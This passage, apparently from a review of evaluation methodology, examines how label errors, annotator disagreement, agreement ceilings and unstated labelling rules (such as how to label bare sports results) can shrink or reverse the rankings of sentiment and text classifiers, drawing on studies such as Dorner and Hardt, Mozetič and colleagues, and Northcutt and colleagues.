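
Small test sets make the problem worse. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) compared Jev with DeBERTa-v3-large, an older language model trained on only 100 labelled examples. DeBERTa's macro-F1 was 2.3 points higher, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 points lower to 5.8 points higher. Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the same 100 examples, beat Jev by 7.0 points, and that interval excluded zero.

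### More texts or cleaner labels

With a fixed number of labels, a benchmark's makers can deal with label errors by collecting more texts or by having several people label each one. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared these options for finding the more accurate of two classifiers. They assumed two classes and annotators who are each right more often than not, and proved that one label per text is best when the number of labels is large enough. They could not prove this for small numbers of labels, but a computer search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception.

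In the previous examples, 3,000 labels separate X and Y better when spread over 3,000 texts than when used for three votes on each of 1,000 texts. If each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, which raises the expected gap between X and Y from 1.6 points to 1.9. But the paired statistic is about 2.1 for the 1,000 texts with three votes and 3.1 for the 3,000 texts with one. Even perfect labels on 1,000 texts give only 2.24. Dorner and Hardt show that three votes never widen the gap by more than 1.5 times, whereas tripling the number of texts multiplies the paired statistic by √3, about 1.73.

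Dorner and Hardt name several exceptions. Extra votes are worth buying if the makers need an accurate estimate of a model's score, or if texts are expensive to find. They can also help if the labels are less reliable where the better model is right than where the worse one is. This may well be true of match results, if the better model follows the intended rule and many annotators do not. Dorner and Hardt also advise collecting several labels for a small sample first, to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators. Such a pilot would show that people split over "England lost to France" before the makers spent the main budget.

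Their result depends on taking the majority view of all possible annotators as the truth. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, treat the whole spread of answers as the truth instead and give nearly the opposite advice. They fitted simulations to seven datasets of texts that people had rated on a scale, including the offensive tweets of Leonardelli and colleagues. For many common metrics, five to ten ratings per text were too few, and for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per text could give more reliable comparisons.

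Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, largely reconcile the two by testing several metrics on categorical data. In one set of simulations based on toxicity labels, they allocated 2,500 labels in different ways and counted how often each metric ranked the better model higher.

| Labels per text | Texts | Accuracy | Distance between soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
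| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Accuracy got steadily worse as the labels were concentrated on fewer texts. The measure that compares the shares of annotators who chose each label did recover, and on most of the datasets it reached significance with fewer total labels than accuracy did. Unlike ordinary classifiers, the simulated models gave as many answers to each text as the annotators did. Pandita and colleagues have not checked the results against newly collected data.

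These results assume that an annotator's errors are independent from one text to the next. An annotator who labels every defeat negative breaks that assumption. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated tests in which the same people labelled whole batches of 20 comments, as they had in the original toxicity data. When the simulation kept those batches together, it took 2,500 labels to distinguish two models by accuracy, compared with 500 when the simulation ignored who had labelled what. For F1, the number doubled from 500 to 1,000. Formulas that treat every label as independent will therefore tend to recommend test sets that are too small. Spreading the work over many people helps, even if each text gets only one label.

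### The agreement ceiling

So far we have assumed that every text has one correct label, which a perfect model would always give. When annotators disagree because the text allows more than one reading, no model can match every gold label. The agreement ceiling is the highest expected score for an ideal model.

Suppose all annotators would agree on 80% of the texts in a two-class test and would split 60/40 on each of the other 20%. An ideal model always gives the more popular label, but the majority vote of five randomly drawn annotators sometimes differs. On a split text, at least three of the five choose the popular label with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68.3%. The model's expected accuracy against the majority votes is therefore 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.683, or 93.7%.

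| What the ideal model (or a person) is compared with | Match on split texts | Match overall |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 52.0% | 90.4% |
| Ideal model with one annotator | 60.0% | 92.0% |
| Ideal model with a majority of 3 | 64.8% | 93.0% |
| Ideal model with a majority of 5 | 68.3% | 93.7% |
| Ideal model with a majority of 25 | 84.6% | 96.9% |

The ceiling depends on the labelling procedure as much as on the texts, since it rises as the panel grows. It is also an average, so on 1,000 such texts the ideal model's score would vary by about 1.3 points either way, depending on how the annotators voted.

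The table also shows why a model can score higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. On a text that splits annotators 60/40, two annotators match if both choose the popular label or both choose the other, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the popular label matches a single annotator 60% of the time, and a majority vote more often than that. A model can therefore beat human agreement without understanding the texts better than the annotators do.

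In *JEV versus LLMs*, raters chose one of two statements. On 140 pairs with more than one judgement, two judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time. Jev agreed with 80.1% of the individual judgements, and no model could have agreed with more than 87.1%. That ceiling is generous because it assumes a model that always matches the majority of the same judgements used to test it, and most pairs had only two or three. If the raters had tossed coins and judged each pair twice, the same calculation would give a ceiling of 75%, although no model could expect to agree with more than 50% of new coin tosses.

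A split of this kind also shrinks the gap between models more than the average error rate suggests. The five-person majority in the example picks the less popular label on 6.3% of all texts. If those errors were spread evenly, they would shrink a gap by about 13%. But they all fall on the split texts, and if two models differ only there, a gap of 2 points shrinks to about 0.7. The test set would have to be 7.5 times as large to compensate. Bare results are likely to be among the split texts if the guideline does not say how to label them.

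### Annotators and classifiers in thirteen languages

The idea that human agreement limits a sentiment classifier's performance owes much to Mozetič and colleagues. Their main hypothesis in 2016 was that agreement between annotators gives an approximate upper bound on that performance. The labelling took 83 native speakers an estimated 38 months of full-time work in total. The researchers trained six classifiers on each language, five of them versions of the support vector machine, a standard method before modern language models. They measured people and classifiers on the same scales. The table gives alpha for one person labelling a tweet twice, for two people labelling the same tweet, and for the classifier the researchers chose as representative, followed by accuracy in per cent. Five languages had only one annotator.

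| Language | Same person: alpha | Two people: alpha | Classifier: alpha | Two people: accuracy | Classifier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Bulgarian | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| English | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 49.7 | 61.0 |
| Hungarian | 0.67 | – | 0.47 | – | 67.0 |
| Polish | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
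| Portuguese | 0.61 | – | 0.39 | – | 50.7 |
| Russian | 0.78 | – | 0.49 | – | 60.3 |
| Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 49.7 | 55.9 |
| Slovak | 0.61 | – | 0.46 | – | 68.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 59.7 | 53.8 |
| Spanish | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 45.1 | 53.1 |
| Swedish | 0.68 | – | 0.52 | – | 61.6 |

The classifier's accuracy is higher than the agreement between two people in six of the eight datasets that have both figures. By alpha, the classifier is clearly ahead in German and in the Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian set, and about level in Albanian and Bulgarian. Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement below about 0.4 is too low to estimate the limit and points to a problem with the annotation. That rule excludes all of these languages. But in their dataset of tweets about Dow Jones companies, two people agreed at 0.44 and the classifier reached 0.48. Agreement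 is not an upper bound on classifier performance, for the reason given in the ceiling example, but it is still a rough guide to how hard the task is.

The evidence is better for Mozetič and colleagues' practical advice. The Polish classifier stopped improving at about 150,000 tweets, when its alpha was close to the alpha between two people, so the remaining 70,000 or so labels did not improve it. The English classifier was still improving at 90,000. The choice of method mattered much less than the labels. When they ranked their six classifiers within each language and compared the average ranks, they found no statistically significant difference among the top ones.

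When two annotators disagreed, the researchers merged neutral and negative into a gold label of negative, neutral and positive into positive, and positive and negative into neutral. If one annotator labelled a reported defeat negative and another labelled it neutral, the classifier had to answer "negative" to be marked correct.

### Why alpha and accuracy do not compare

The English annotators score higher than the classifier on accuracy, 67.5% to 63.9%. Their alpha of 0.61 can't be compared directly with the classifier's accuracy, because alpha corrects for chance. The version of alpha that Mozetič and colleagues used also counts a clash between positive and negative as four times as serious as one between neutral and either.

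In the special case where two classes are equally common and each annotator makes independent random errors with probability e, alpha between two annotators is (1 − 2e)². With e at 10%, alpha is 0.64, the same two annotators agree on 82% of texts, and a perfect model matches 90% of either person's labels. If the gold labels come from one annotator per text, the test set must grow by a factor of 1 ÷ alpha, which is the 1.56 in the earlier example.

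The conversion works only when the classes are equal in size. If 10% of the texts are negative and the error rate is still 10%, two annotators still agree on 82% of the texts and the perfect model still scores 90%, but alpha drops to 0.39.

Alpha and accuracy can also rank models differently. Mozetič and colleagues tested two classifiers on tweets about environmental issues. The one trained on general English tweets had an accuracy of 60.4% and an alpha of 0.24, while the one trained on environmental tweets had a lower accuracy, 55.6%, but a higher alpha, 0.40. About 60% of the tweets were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have been about as accurate as the general classifier.

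## How a labelling rule can reverse a ranking

Random label errors shrink the gap between two models' accuracies, but on average the better model stays ahead, provided the errors are equally likely on every text. A labelling rule changes the labels of only one kind of text, so it can reverse the ranking of two models that label that kind of text differently.

### Errors in one class

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and the annotators marked 20% of the negative ones as positive, perhaps because they mistook polite complaints for praise. Model A labels 90% of the positive texts and 96% of the negative texts correctly. Model B labels 95% and 90% correctly, respectively.

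| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive texts | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Negative texts, true labels | 96.0% | 90.0% |
| **All texts, true labels** | **93.0%** | **92.5%** |
| Negative texts, labels with errors | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| **All texts, labels with errors** | **83.8%** | **84.5%** |

The errors cut A's lead on the negative texts from 6 points to 3.6, because A is marked wrong whenever it correctly recognises a complaint that the annotators took for praise. B keeps its 5-point lead on the positive texts and comes out ahead overall. B overtakes A once the annotators mislabel more than about 8% of the negative texts, or 4% of the whole test set.

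In the table, a tenth of the gold labels are wrong. If the same number of errors had been spread at random across both classes, A would still have led B by 84.4% to 84.0%. The reversal also depends on each model being better on a different class. If A were better on both, errors in one class could not put B ahead unless more than half the labels in that class were wrong.

Real errors do cluster by class. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked all 400,000 pages of a standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 types. They judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

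### Match results under two rules

In this invented example, a test set of 1,000 texts contains 100 bare results such as "England lost to France". Under a neutral rule, all 100 have the gold label neutral. Under an outcome rule, a reported defeat is negative and a reported win is positive. Model A usually labels bare results neutral, so it matches the neutral rule 80 times and the outcome rule 20 times. Model B usually labels them by outcome, and it matches the neutral rule 20 times and the outcome rule 80 times. On the other 900 texts, A is right 90% of the time and B 88%.

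| Correct answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Other texts (900) | 810 | 792 |
| Bare results (100), neutral rule | 80 | 20 |
| **Total, neutral rule** | **890** | **812** |
| Bare results (100), outcome rule | 20 | 80 |
| **Total, outcome rule** | **830** | **872** |

Model A wins by 78 texts under one rule and loses by 42 under the other, although neither model's answers have changed. A significance test would not reveal this problem, because it takes the gold labels as given. McNemar's test, for example, would find both leads significant at the 5% level, however little the two models' mistakes overlap.

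If the guideline does not mention results, some of the 100 labels will probably follow one rule and some the other. If p is the share of bare results labelled under the outcome rule, A's lead is 78 − 120p, so B leads when p is above 0.65.

Near that point, even the number of annotators can determine whether A or B ranks higher. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would label any given bare result by its outcome and the other 40% would call it neutral. With one annotator per text, about 60 of the 100 gold labels follow the outcome rule, and A leads by 6 texts. With a majority vote of five, about 68 do, and B leads by 4. Leads that small could easily be due to chance, but using five annotators systematically shifts the result towards B.

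If every label follows the outcome rule, B needs far fewer than 100 bare results in the test set to win. On average, B gains 0.6 of a text on A for each bare result, and A gains only 0.02 of a text on B for each other text. B therefore overtakes A when bare results make up about 3.2% of the test set, or 33 texts in 1,000.

### How models come to follow different rules

A 60-point difference on one kind of sentence is large, and it is plausible only because real models get their treatment of bare results from different sources.

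The oldest tools look up each word's score in a list and add up the scores. Such a tool will call "England lost to France" negative if "lost" has a negative score, as it did in the tool that Kollrack and colleagues used on tweets about NFL teams. In *Correlating Twitter Sentiment with Basketball Game Events and Characteristics*, Dimitrova (2015) ran a similar tool, SentiStrength, on 14,440 tweets from 30 basketball games and found a strong positive correlation between the average sentiment of fans' tweets and the outcome of the game. As with the NFL tweets, some of that correlation may come from fans reporting the score. Dimitrova also notes that "crazy" and "nasty" are praise for a shot and criticism of a politician, and recommends separate word lists for sport. A general list can therefore apply an outcome rule to results and misclassify opinions about play.

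A trained classifier learns how to treat sports results from labelled examples, without anyone writing down a rule. Miraoui (2022), in *Analyzing sports commentary in order to automatically recognize events and extract insights*, applied a sentiment model developed for tweets to about 10,000 sentences of live football commentary. The commentary came from websites that tag each sentence with the type of event. For each type, Miraoui reported how often the model gave the more common of the positive and negative labels, leaving out neutral.

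| Event | More common polar label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty conceded | negative | 100% |
| Yellow card | negative | 74.0% |
| Red card | negative | 70% |
| Second yellow card | negative | 38.3% |
| Foul | negative | 18.8% |
| Attempt on goal | negative | 6.0% |
| Corner | positive | 2.6% |
| Free kick won | positive | 0.5% |

The model labelled most of the commentary neutral, as the neutral rule would require, but labelled most bookings negative. It was about half as likely to label a second yellow card negative as a first, even though a second is worse because the player is sent off. The model was probably responding more to the wording of the sentences than to what the events meant for either team.

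The commentary had no sentiment labels, so the percentages measure how often the model assigned each label, not how often it was right. Penalties were among the rarest events in the data, and the 100% may come from only a few sentences. The test shows that one classifier can label some reported events neutral and others negative. None of the event types is a final result, so the test does not show how the classifier would label "England lost to France".

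Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, show how far classifiers can diverge when they learn the same label name from different datasets. They trained one network on three sets of English texts with emotion labels: GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). The network had a separate output for each dataset, so each text got three fear scores, one in the style of each set of annotators. Of the same 2,765 BRIGHTER texts, the BRIGHTER output classed 70.8% as fearful and the GoEmotions output classed 7.6%.

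The two outputs nevertheless ranked the texts in almost the same order, from least to most fearful, with a correlation of 0.897. They differed mainly in the cut-off for labelling a text fearful, and a user could bring them closer by moving it. Much of the difference across the 30 comparisons in the study came from how common each emotion was in the training data.

Surprise was harder to reconcile because the outputs differed on which texts expressed it. The XED and BRIGHTER rankings of the BRIGHTER texts had a correlation of only 0.329, and changing the cut-off cannot fix a difference in ranking. For example, the text "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won." was near the 77th percentile for surprise in the XED ranking and near the 5th in the BRIGHTER ranking.

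Sports results reported without comment could cause either problem. If two models both place "England lost to France" on the border between neutral and negative, a small adjustment will make them agree. If one model groups it with weather reports and the other with complaints, an adjustment that corrects the labels on sports results will make other labels wrong.

The choice of training data also reversed a comparison between two collections of tweets. Öhman and Koufakou scored tweets collected for a 2018 contest, one batch from 2016 and one from 2017. On the raw scores, all three outputs agreed about which batch showed more surprise. But when they ranked all the tweets by score and compared the average ranks, the BRIGHTER output showed more surprise in the 2016 batch and the XED output showed more in the 2017 batch. The 95% intervals for both differences excluded zero. The human labels showed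 almost no difference between the batches, so they could not show which output was right.

These results don't show that annotation guidelines caused the differences, because the three datasets also contain different kinds of text. A model trained on subtitles may misread tweets whatever its annotators were told. GoEmotions has a separate label for nervousness, which might have drawn texts away from fear, but combining the two labels hardly narrowed the gap with BRIGHTER.

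General language models learn from texts that treat sports results in many ways, and a short prompt doesn't specify which way to follow. The best evidence on sport comes from *RuSentNE-2023* (Golubev, Rusnachenko and Loukachevitch, 2023), a contest on sentiment towards people, organisations and countries in Russian news. Some annotators treated victories and defeats as factual information, while others treated them as positive or negative sentiment towards the athletes. Some also marked competing athletes as hostile to each other, which the organisers considered a mistake. ChatGPT, which the organisers tested on the same sentences, varied in a similar way. Such a model may follow neither rule reliably and match each about half the time.

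### Learning a benchmark's unstated rule

Most benchmarks come with a training set that the same annotators labelled under the same guideline. A classifier trained on it learns to reproduce those labels, including the annotators' unwritten habits. If they marked defeats as negative, the classifier will tend to do the same on the test set. A model given only a prompt has to guess how they labelled such cases. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three reasons why a model's answer can differ from the gold label. The model may misapply a clear rule, the written rules may not cover the case, or the gold label may itself be ambiguous or inconsistent. Training on the benchmark's own labels helps with gaps in the rules. It also helps with ambiguous or inconsistent gold labels if the annotators' departures from the rules follow a pattern.

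The RuSentNE data follow a rule of this kind for bad events. When a sentence showed that the writer admired someone who had been hurt or had died, the annotators marked the sentiment towards that person as positive. One example reports that the "legendary" Chuck Berry fainted at a concert. Rusnachenko, Golubev and Loukachevitch (2024), in *Large Language Models in Targeted Sentiment Analysis for Russian*, found that prompted models answered "negative" to such sentences because of the event, while models trained on the contest's data got most of them right. A report that an admired team had lost would raise the same question of whether to label the event or the writer's attitude.

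Trained models also scored much higher overall than prompted ones. On the test sentences, machine-translated into English, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 54.6 with its better prompt, averaged over the positive and negative classes. Flan-T5 XL, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, scored 35.4 before training and 68.2 afterwards with the same prompt. Much besides the annotators' rules contributed to that gain, such as learning how common neutral labels are. The gap between trained and prompted models also depends on the prompt, since Golubev and colleagues had got 60.1 from ChatGPT with a differently worded question.

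*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) suggests that this advantage is common. It compared Jev, the commercial classifier, with the published methods on 46 test sets from 23 papers. Jev received the papers' label definitions but no training. It matched or beat all 8 methods that had not learned from their paper's own labels, but only 4 of the 38 that had.

They attributed 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to labelling conventions that the label names do not state. In a dataset of hateful posts, for example, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the gold labels.

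The attribution is less certain than the count makes it appear. A language model drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them. When Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences stating the conventions to Jev's questions, scores rose by only 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). A full search for better questions, which used labelled examples, added 14.4 points. Either the sentences captured the conventions poorly or much of the shortfall had other causes. None of the papers covers ordinary sentiment, and the researchers deliberately included hard cases.

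Kim and colleagues similarly attribute prompted models' low scores on biomedical texts mainly to a mismatch with the benchmark's conventions, not to missing knowledge.

Scores on the document benchmark are a more striking sign that models learn conventions, or plain errors. If about 10.5% of the gold labels are wrong, a model that always gave the right answer would score about 89.5%. The best published score is 98.8%. Assuming that the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, that model must agree with at least 9.3 of the 10.5 points of wrong labels. Some of this is memorization, since about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The benchmark's makers published no definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write the criteria themselves. Some of what they count as errors may be conventions that the earlier annotators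 followed consistently.

A rule that a model has learned this way can be hard to override. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) paired each label name with another category's definition in three sets of political texts. On news reports of protests, a small open model, Mistral-7B, followed the swapped definitions 10.8% of the time and the original labels 55.8% of the time. The researchers then trained two small models on the original labels and repeated the test. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. Agreement with the swapped definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2 points.

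Swapping definitions is a harsher test than asking a model to treat defeats as neutral, and both models are old. Still, a classifier trained on data that labels defeats negative could do worse on a benchmark that labels them neutral than a model with no such training. Outside sentiment, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* that correcting the test labels raised the scores of prompted models and lowered the score of a classifier trained on the uncorrected labels.

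Trained models do not always outperform prompted ones. In a Turkish test with positive, neutral and negative labels, *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that trained models outperformed every prompted one, and that the neutral class was the main source of errors. But on the Nepali tweets of Baral and colleagues, the best prompted and trained models were about level on three classes. The prompt repeated the annotators' instructions, including the rule to judge the writer's sentiment and not the event. Including this rule may have removed the trained models' advantage. It also helped that the prompted models were among the strongest available and that the benchmark excluded sentences whose polarity the annotators disagreed about.

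### Whether such sentences are too rare to matter

An obvious objection is that few test texts are bare results. Film reviews contain almost none, so a rule about match results can't affect a ranking on IMDB or SST-2. On tweets and news, it depends on how close the models are. If one model leads by g points on the other texts and trails by d points on bare results, the order reverses when bare results exceed this share of the test:

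share = g ÷ (g + d)

| Lead on the other texts | Share needed if d = 60 | Share needed if d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| 2 points | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 1 point | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 points | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 points | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The objection is sound when models are 5 points apart but weak when they are half a point apart, and published leads are often that small. On the document benchmark, where a tenth of the labels were in doubt, successive versions of one well-known model improved by 0.82 and then 0.19 points.

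The RuSentNE contest was closer still. The top two entries scored 66.67 and 66.64 on the official measure, the average F1 of the positive and negative classes, and they swapped places when the organisers included the neutral class. The test had 1,947 sentences, of which 243 were negative. Suppose the gold label for a sentence about a defeat was negative, and the winner labelled it negative but the runner-up labelled it neutral. Changing the gold label to neutral would have moved the gap by about 0.2 points in the runner-up's favour, roughly seven times the winner's lead, if each system used the negative label about as often as the annotators did. Golubev and colleagues do not say how many of the sentences were about sport, so it is unknown whether the test contained such a sentence.

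A rule about reported events also applies outside sport. If it makes "England lost to France" neutral, it probably makes "Profits fell by 8%" and "The minister lost her seat" neutral too. A test set drawn from news could easily contain enough such sentences to affect a ranking, even if it had no sports pages.

A stronger reply to the worry is that models may share the same default. If two models both answer "negative" to every reported defeat, changing the rule shifts both scores equally and their order stays the same. Šuppa and Kopčan found some evidence of a shared default among prompted models. They ran three rivals of Jev on 45 of the test sets, and each rival landed in the same broad group as Jev (better than the paper's method, worse than it, or worse than a prompted language model too) on 37 to 41 of them. All three also fell short on every test set where the researchers had blamed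 Jev's shortfall on an unstated convention. Similar scores don't guarantee the same answers to the same texts, but a reversal seems most likely when one model has learned from the benchmark's labels and the other has only a prompt.

No study appears to have measured a ranking reversal caused by sports results. Golubev and colleagues come closest. They report that both annotators and ChatGPT were inconsistent about victories and defeats, but they did not rescore the entries under each rule. Rescoring would only require marking the bare results in an existing test set, then scoring the models' saved answers twice, once with those results labelled neutral and once labelled by the outcome.

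## What happened to rankings when real test labels were corrected

Researchers have corrected the gold labels of other benchmarks, rescored the same models and compared the two rankings. In some cases the order hardly changed, but in one the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old.

### Label errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, including IMDB's film reviews and Amazon's product reviews. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they first picked out suspects with a method called confident learning:

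1. Train a model on part of the data and run it on the rest, so that every text gets a probability for each label from a model that never saw that text's gold label.
2. Compare the predictions with the gold labels to estimate how often texts of one true class carry the label of another, for instance how many negative reviews are marked positive.
3. Add up these mismatches to estimate the number of errors, and flag that many texts, starting with those where the gold label's probability falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

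The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the individual text. A labelling rule for match results breaks that assumption. A model trained on labels that follow such a rule will not flag "England lost to France" as a possible error.

Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item. They saw the gold label and the model's predicted label, and could choose either, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the gold label as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors, which puts the error rate across the ten sets at 3.3% or more. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked most of the unflagged items. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged pictures from ImageNet, a large image dataset, they found problems with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues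 therefore estimate that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, up from their first figure of 6%.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, suspected that some crowdworkers had answered without reading. They repeated the check on the same reviews with stricter controls, and Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.131 to 0.464 on IMDB and from 0.014 to 0.556 on Amazon.

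| | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 25,000 | 9,996,437 |
| Flagged as suspect | 1,310 | 533,249 |
| Checked by people | 1,310 | 1,000 |
| First check: majority for a different label | 173 | 302 |
| First check: no majority | 552 | 430 |
| **First check: estimated error rate** | **2.9%** | **3.9%** |
| Stricter check: majority for a different label | 183 | 357 |
| Stricter check: no majority | 358 | 153 |
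| **Stricter check: implied error rate** | **2.2%** | **2.7%** |

Most of the IMDB "errors" are reviews the workers could not agree on. Only about 0.7% of the reviews have a gold label that most readers would replace. The gold labels in both sets come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so a mismatch can mean that the text fails to convey what its author thought. One IMDB review labeled negative ends "Definitely would recommend", which looks like a simple mistake. Another, labeled positive, praises the soundtrack and calls the content "pretty horrible". If its author did give the film a high rating, the label matches the author's opinion but not the text.

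Even a 0.7% label error rate is large compared with the gaps between current models. Of the twelve models tested on 10,000 IMDB reviews, the top two differed by only 13 correct answers. If those reviews are typical, most readers would reverse the gold label on about 70. Whether correcting those labels would change the ranking depends on how often each model already agrees with the readers on them.

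### The full test set and the mislabelled part

Northcutt and colleagues compared rankings only on two image sets, not on reviews. They used 34 existing models for ImageNet and 13 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. The order of the models was essentially unchanged on the full corrected test sets. This is limited reassurance, because the corrected labels made up only 2.9% of the ImageNet pictures they scored, and they estimated that most of the errors remained.

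The rankings changed greatly when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on the images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first of 34 on the original, wrong labels for these images but 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, one of the smallest models, went from last to first, and the larger ResNet-50 went from 20th to 2nd. They suggest that large models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes, and that years of choosing designs by their test scores may have rewarded this.

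To see when such images would affect the overall ranking, they randomly deleted correctly labelled images, which raised the share of corrected ones. Once that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after the share rose by about 5 percentage points. The larger models generally stayed ahead on the original labels, so anyone who had only those labels would have chosen the worse model.

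The 9% applies to ImageNet's errors and is not a reliable estimate for sentiment data. Deleting images also produced an unusual test set, because it gave more weight to images on which a model had already disagreed with the annotators. A naturally noisier test set might contain other kinds of error.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a case similar to NASNet's among reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. One leading reward model matched the wrong label on 78% of mislabeled items, against 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the test data or tuned too closely to the benchmark. Correcting those labels would lower its score more than its rivals' scores.

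### Choosing a model with noisy labels

Label errors can also mislead developers before the final test. Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, a separate set of labelled texts. Chong and colleagues trained 40 versions for each of four datasets and deliberately added wrong labels, so they knew the correct ones. They then used a language model to find the labels most likely to be wrong and corrected those. The table shows the chosen version's true rank among the 40 (1 is best) and its accuracy on clean labels.

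| Data | Wrong labels | Rank, chosen on noisy labels | Rank, chosen on corrected labels | True accuracy, noisy / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 5% | 10 | 4 | 94.2% / 95.1% |
| Amazon | 5% | 1 | 5 | 91.0% / 90.8% |
| Tweets | 5% | 3 | 2 | 92.8% / 93.0% |
| Tweets | 20% | 10 | 8 | 82.0% / 82.0% |

Correcting the labels led to a better choice on IMDB and in both tweet tests, and to a slightly worse one on Amazon. The differences in accuracy are small except on IMDB. The tweet task was to label each word's part of speech, not sentiment. All the versions started from similar pretrained models, so the test shows more about how label errors affect the tuning of one system than about how they affect a public ranking of different systems.

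The scores changed much more than the rankings. On IMDB, the version chosen with noisy labels scored 90.1% on noisy test labels, but its actual accuracy was 94.2%.

### Tweets relabelled from the author's other posts

The most direct test on sentiment is *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a sentiment label should describe the person who wrote the post, and that one short text often reveals too little about that person. They took tweets from three existing datasets, covering stance on issues such as abortion, sentiment towards a topic, and hate speech. For each tweet they found two more by the same author, on the same subject where possible. Three of the researchers then labelled the author's attitude from all three posts, using search engines but no language models. Their agreement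 (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 for stance, 0.71 for sentiment and 0.52 for hate speech, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

The new labels differed from the old for 31.7% of the stance tweets, 23.3% of the sentiment tweets and 48.7% of the hate-speech tweets. The hate-speech figure does not describe the whole dataset, because the researchers chose only posts on which the original annotators disagreed. The researchers gave three language models the same three posts. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

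| Task (number of tweets) | Labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance (491) | old | 64.8 | 64.6 | 61.5 |
| | new | 92.5 | 87.6 | 79.0 |
| Sentiment (120) | old | 78.3 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| | new | 89.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Hate speech (76) | old | 46.1 | 38.2 | 35.5 |
| | new | 65.8 | 60.5 | 53.9 |

Correcting the labels raised scores on stance and hate speech without changing the order of the models. On stance, GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3 grew from one tweet to about 24. On sentiment, GPT-4o fell from joint first to last, and Phi-4 rose from last to joint first. But GPT-4o now trails Phi-4 by only four tweets out of 120. Even if the two models had disagreed on no other tweets, chance alone would produce a 4–0 split, in either direction, one time in eight. The sentiment result therefore doesn't establish that either model is better.

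The ranking also depended on the metric and on what the models could read. On F1 averaged over the two opposing classes, Llama 3 was slightly ahead of GPT-4o on the old stance labels, 68.9 to 68.6, but clearly behind on the new ones, 90.3 to 94.4. When the models saw only the original tweet, Llama 3 beat GPT-4o on the new stance labels, 74.1% to 69.3%.

Some of the old labels were plain mistakes. Many tweets with the hashtag #repealthe8th were labelled "against" legal abortion, although the hashtag called for the repeal of the Irish constitution's ban. In other cases, Xiao and colleagues replaced one labelling rule with another. They assume that an author's attitude stays stable for a while, so a dedicated Arsenal fan, to use their example, should be positive towards the club throughout. Under this rule, a fan's furious tweet after a defeat would be positive towards Arsenal, whereas a rule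 about the tweet itself would make it negative. The 23.3% partly reflects the difference between these two rules, so calling all of it error assumes that the new rule is the right one.

The high new scores need the same caution. The prompt told the models to assume that the three posts shared one attitude, as the annotators did. Because models and annotators had the same evidence and used the same rule, their agreement is unsurprising.

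### Emotion labels in 2026

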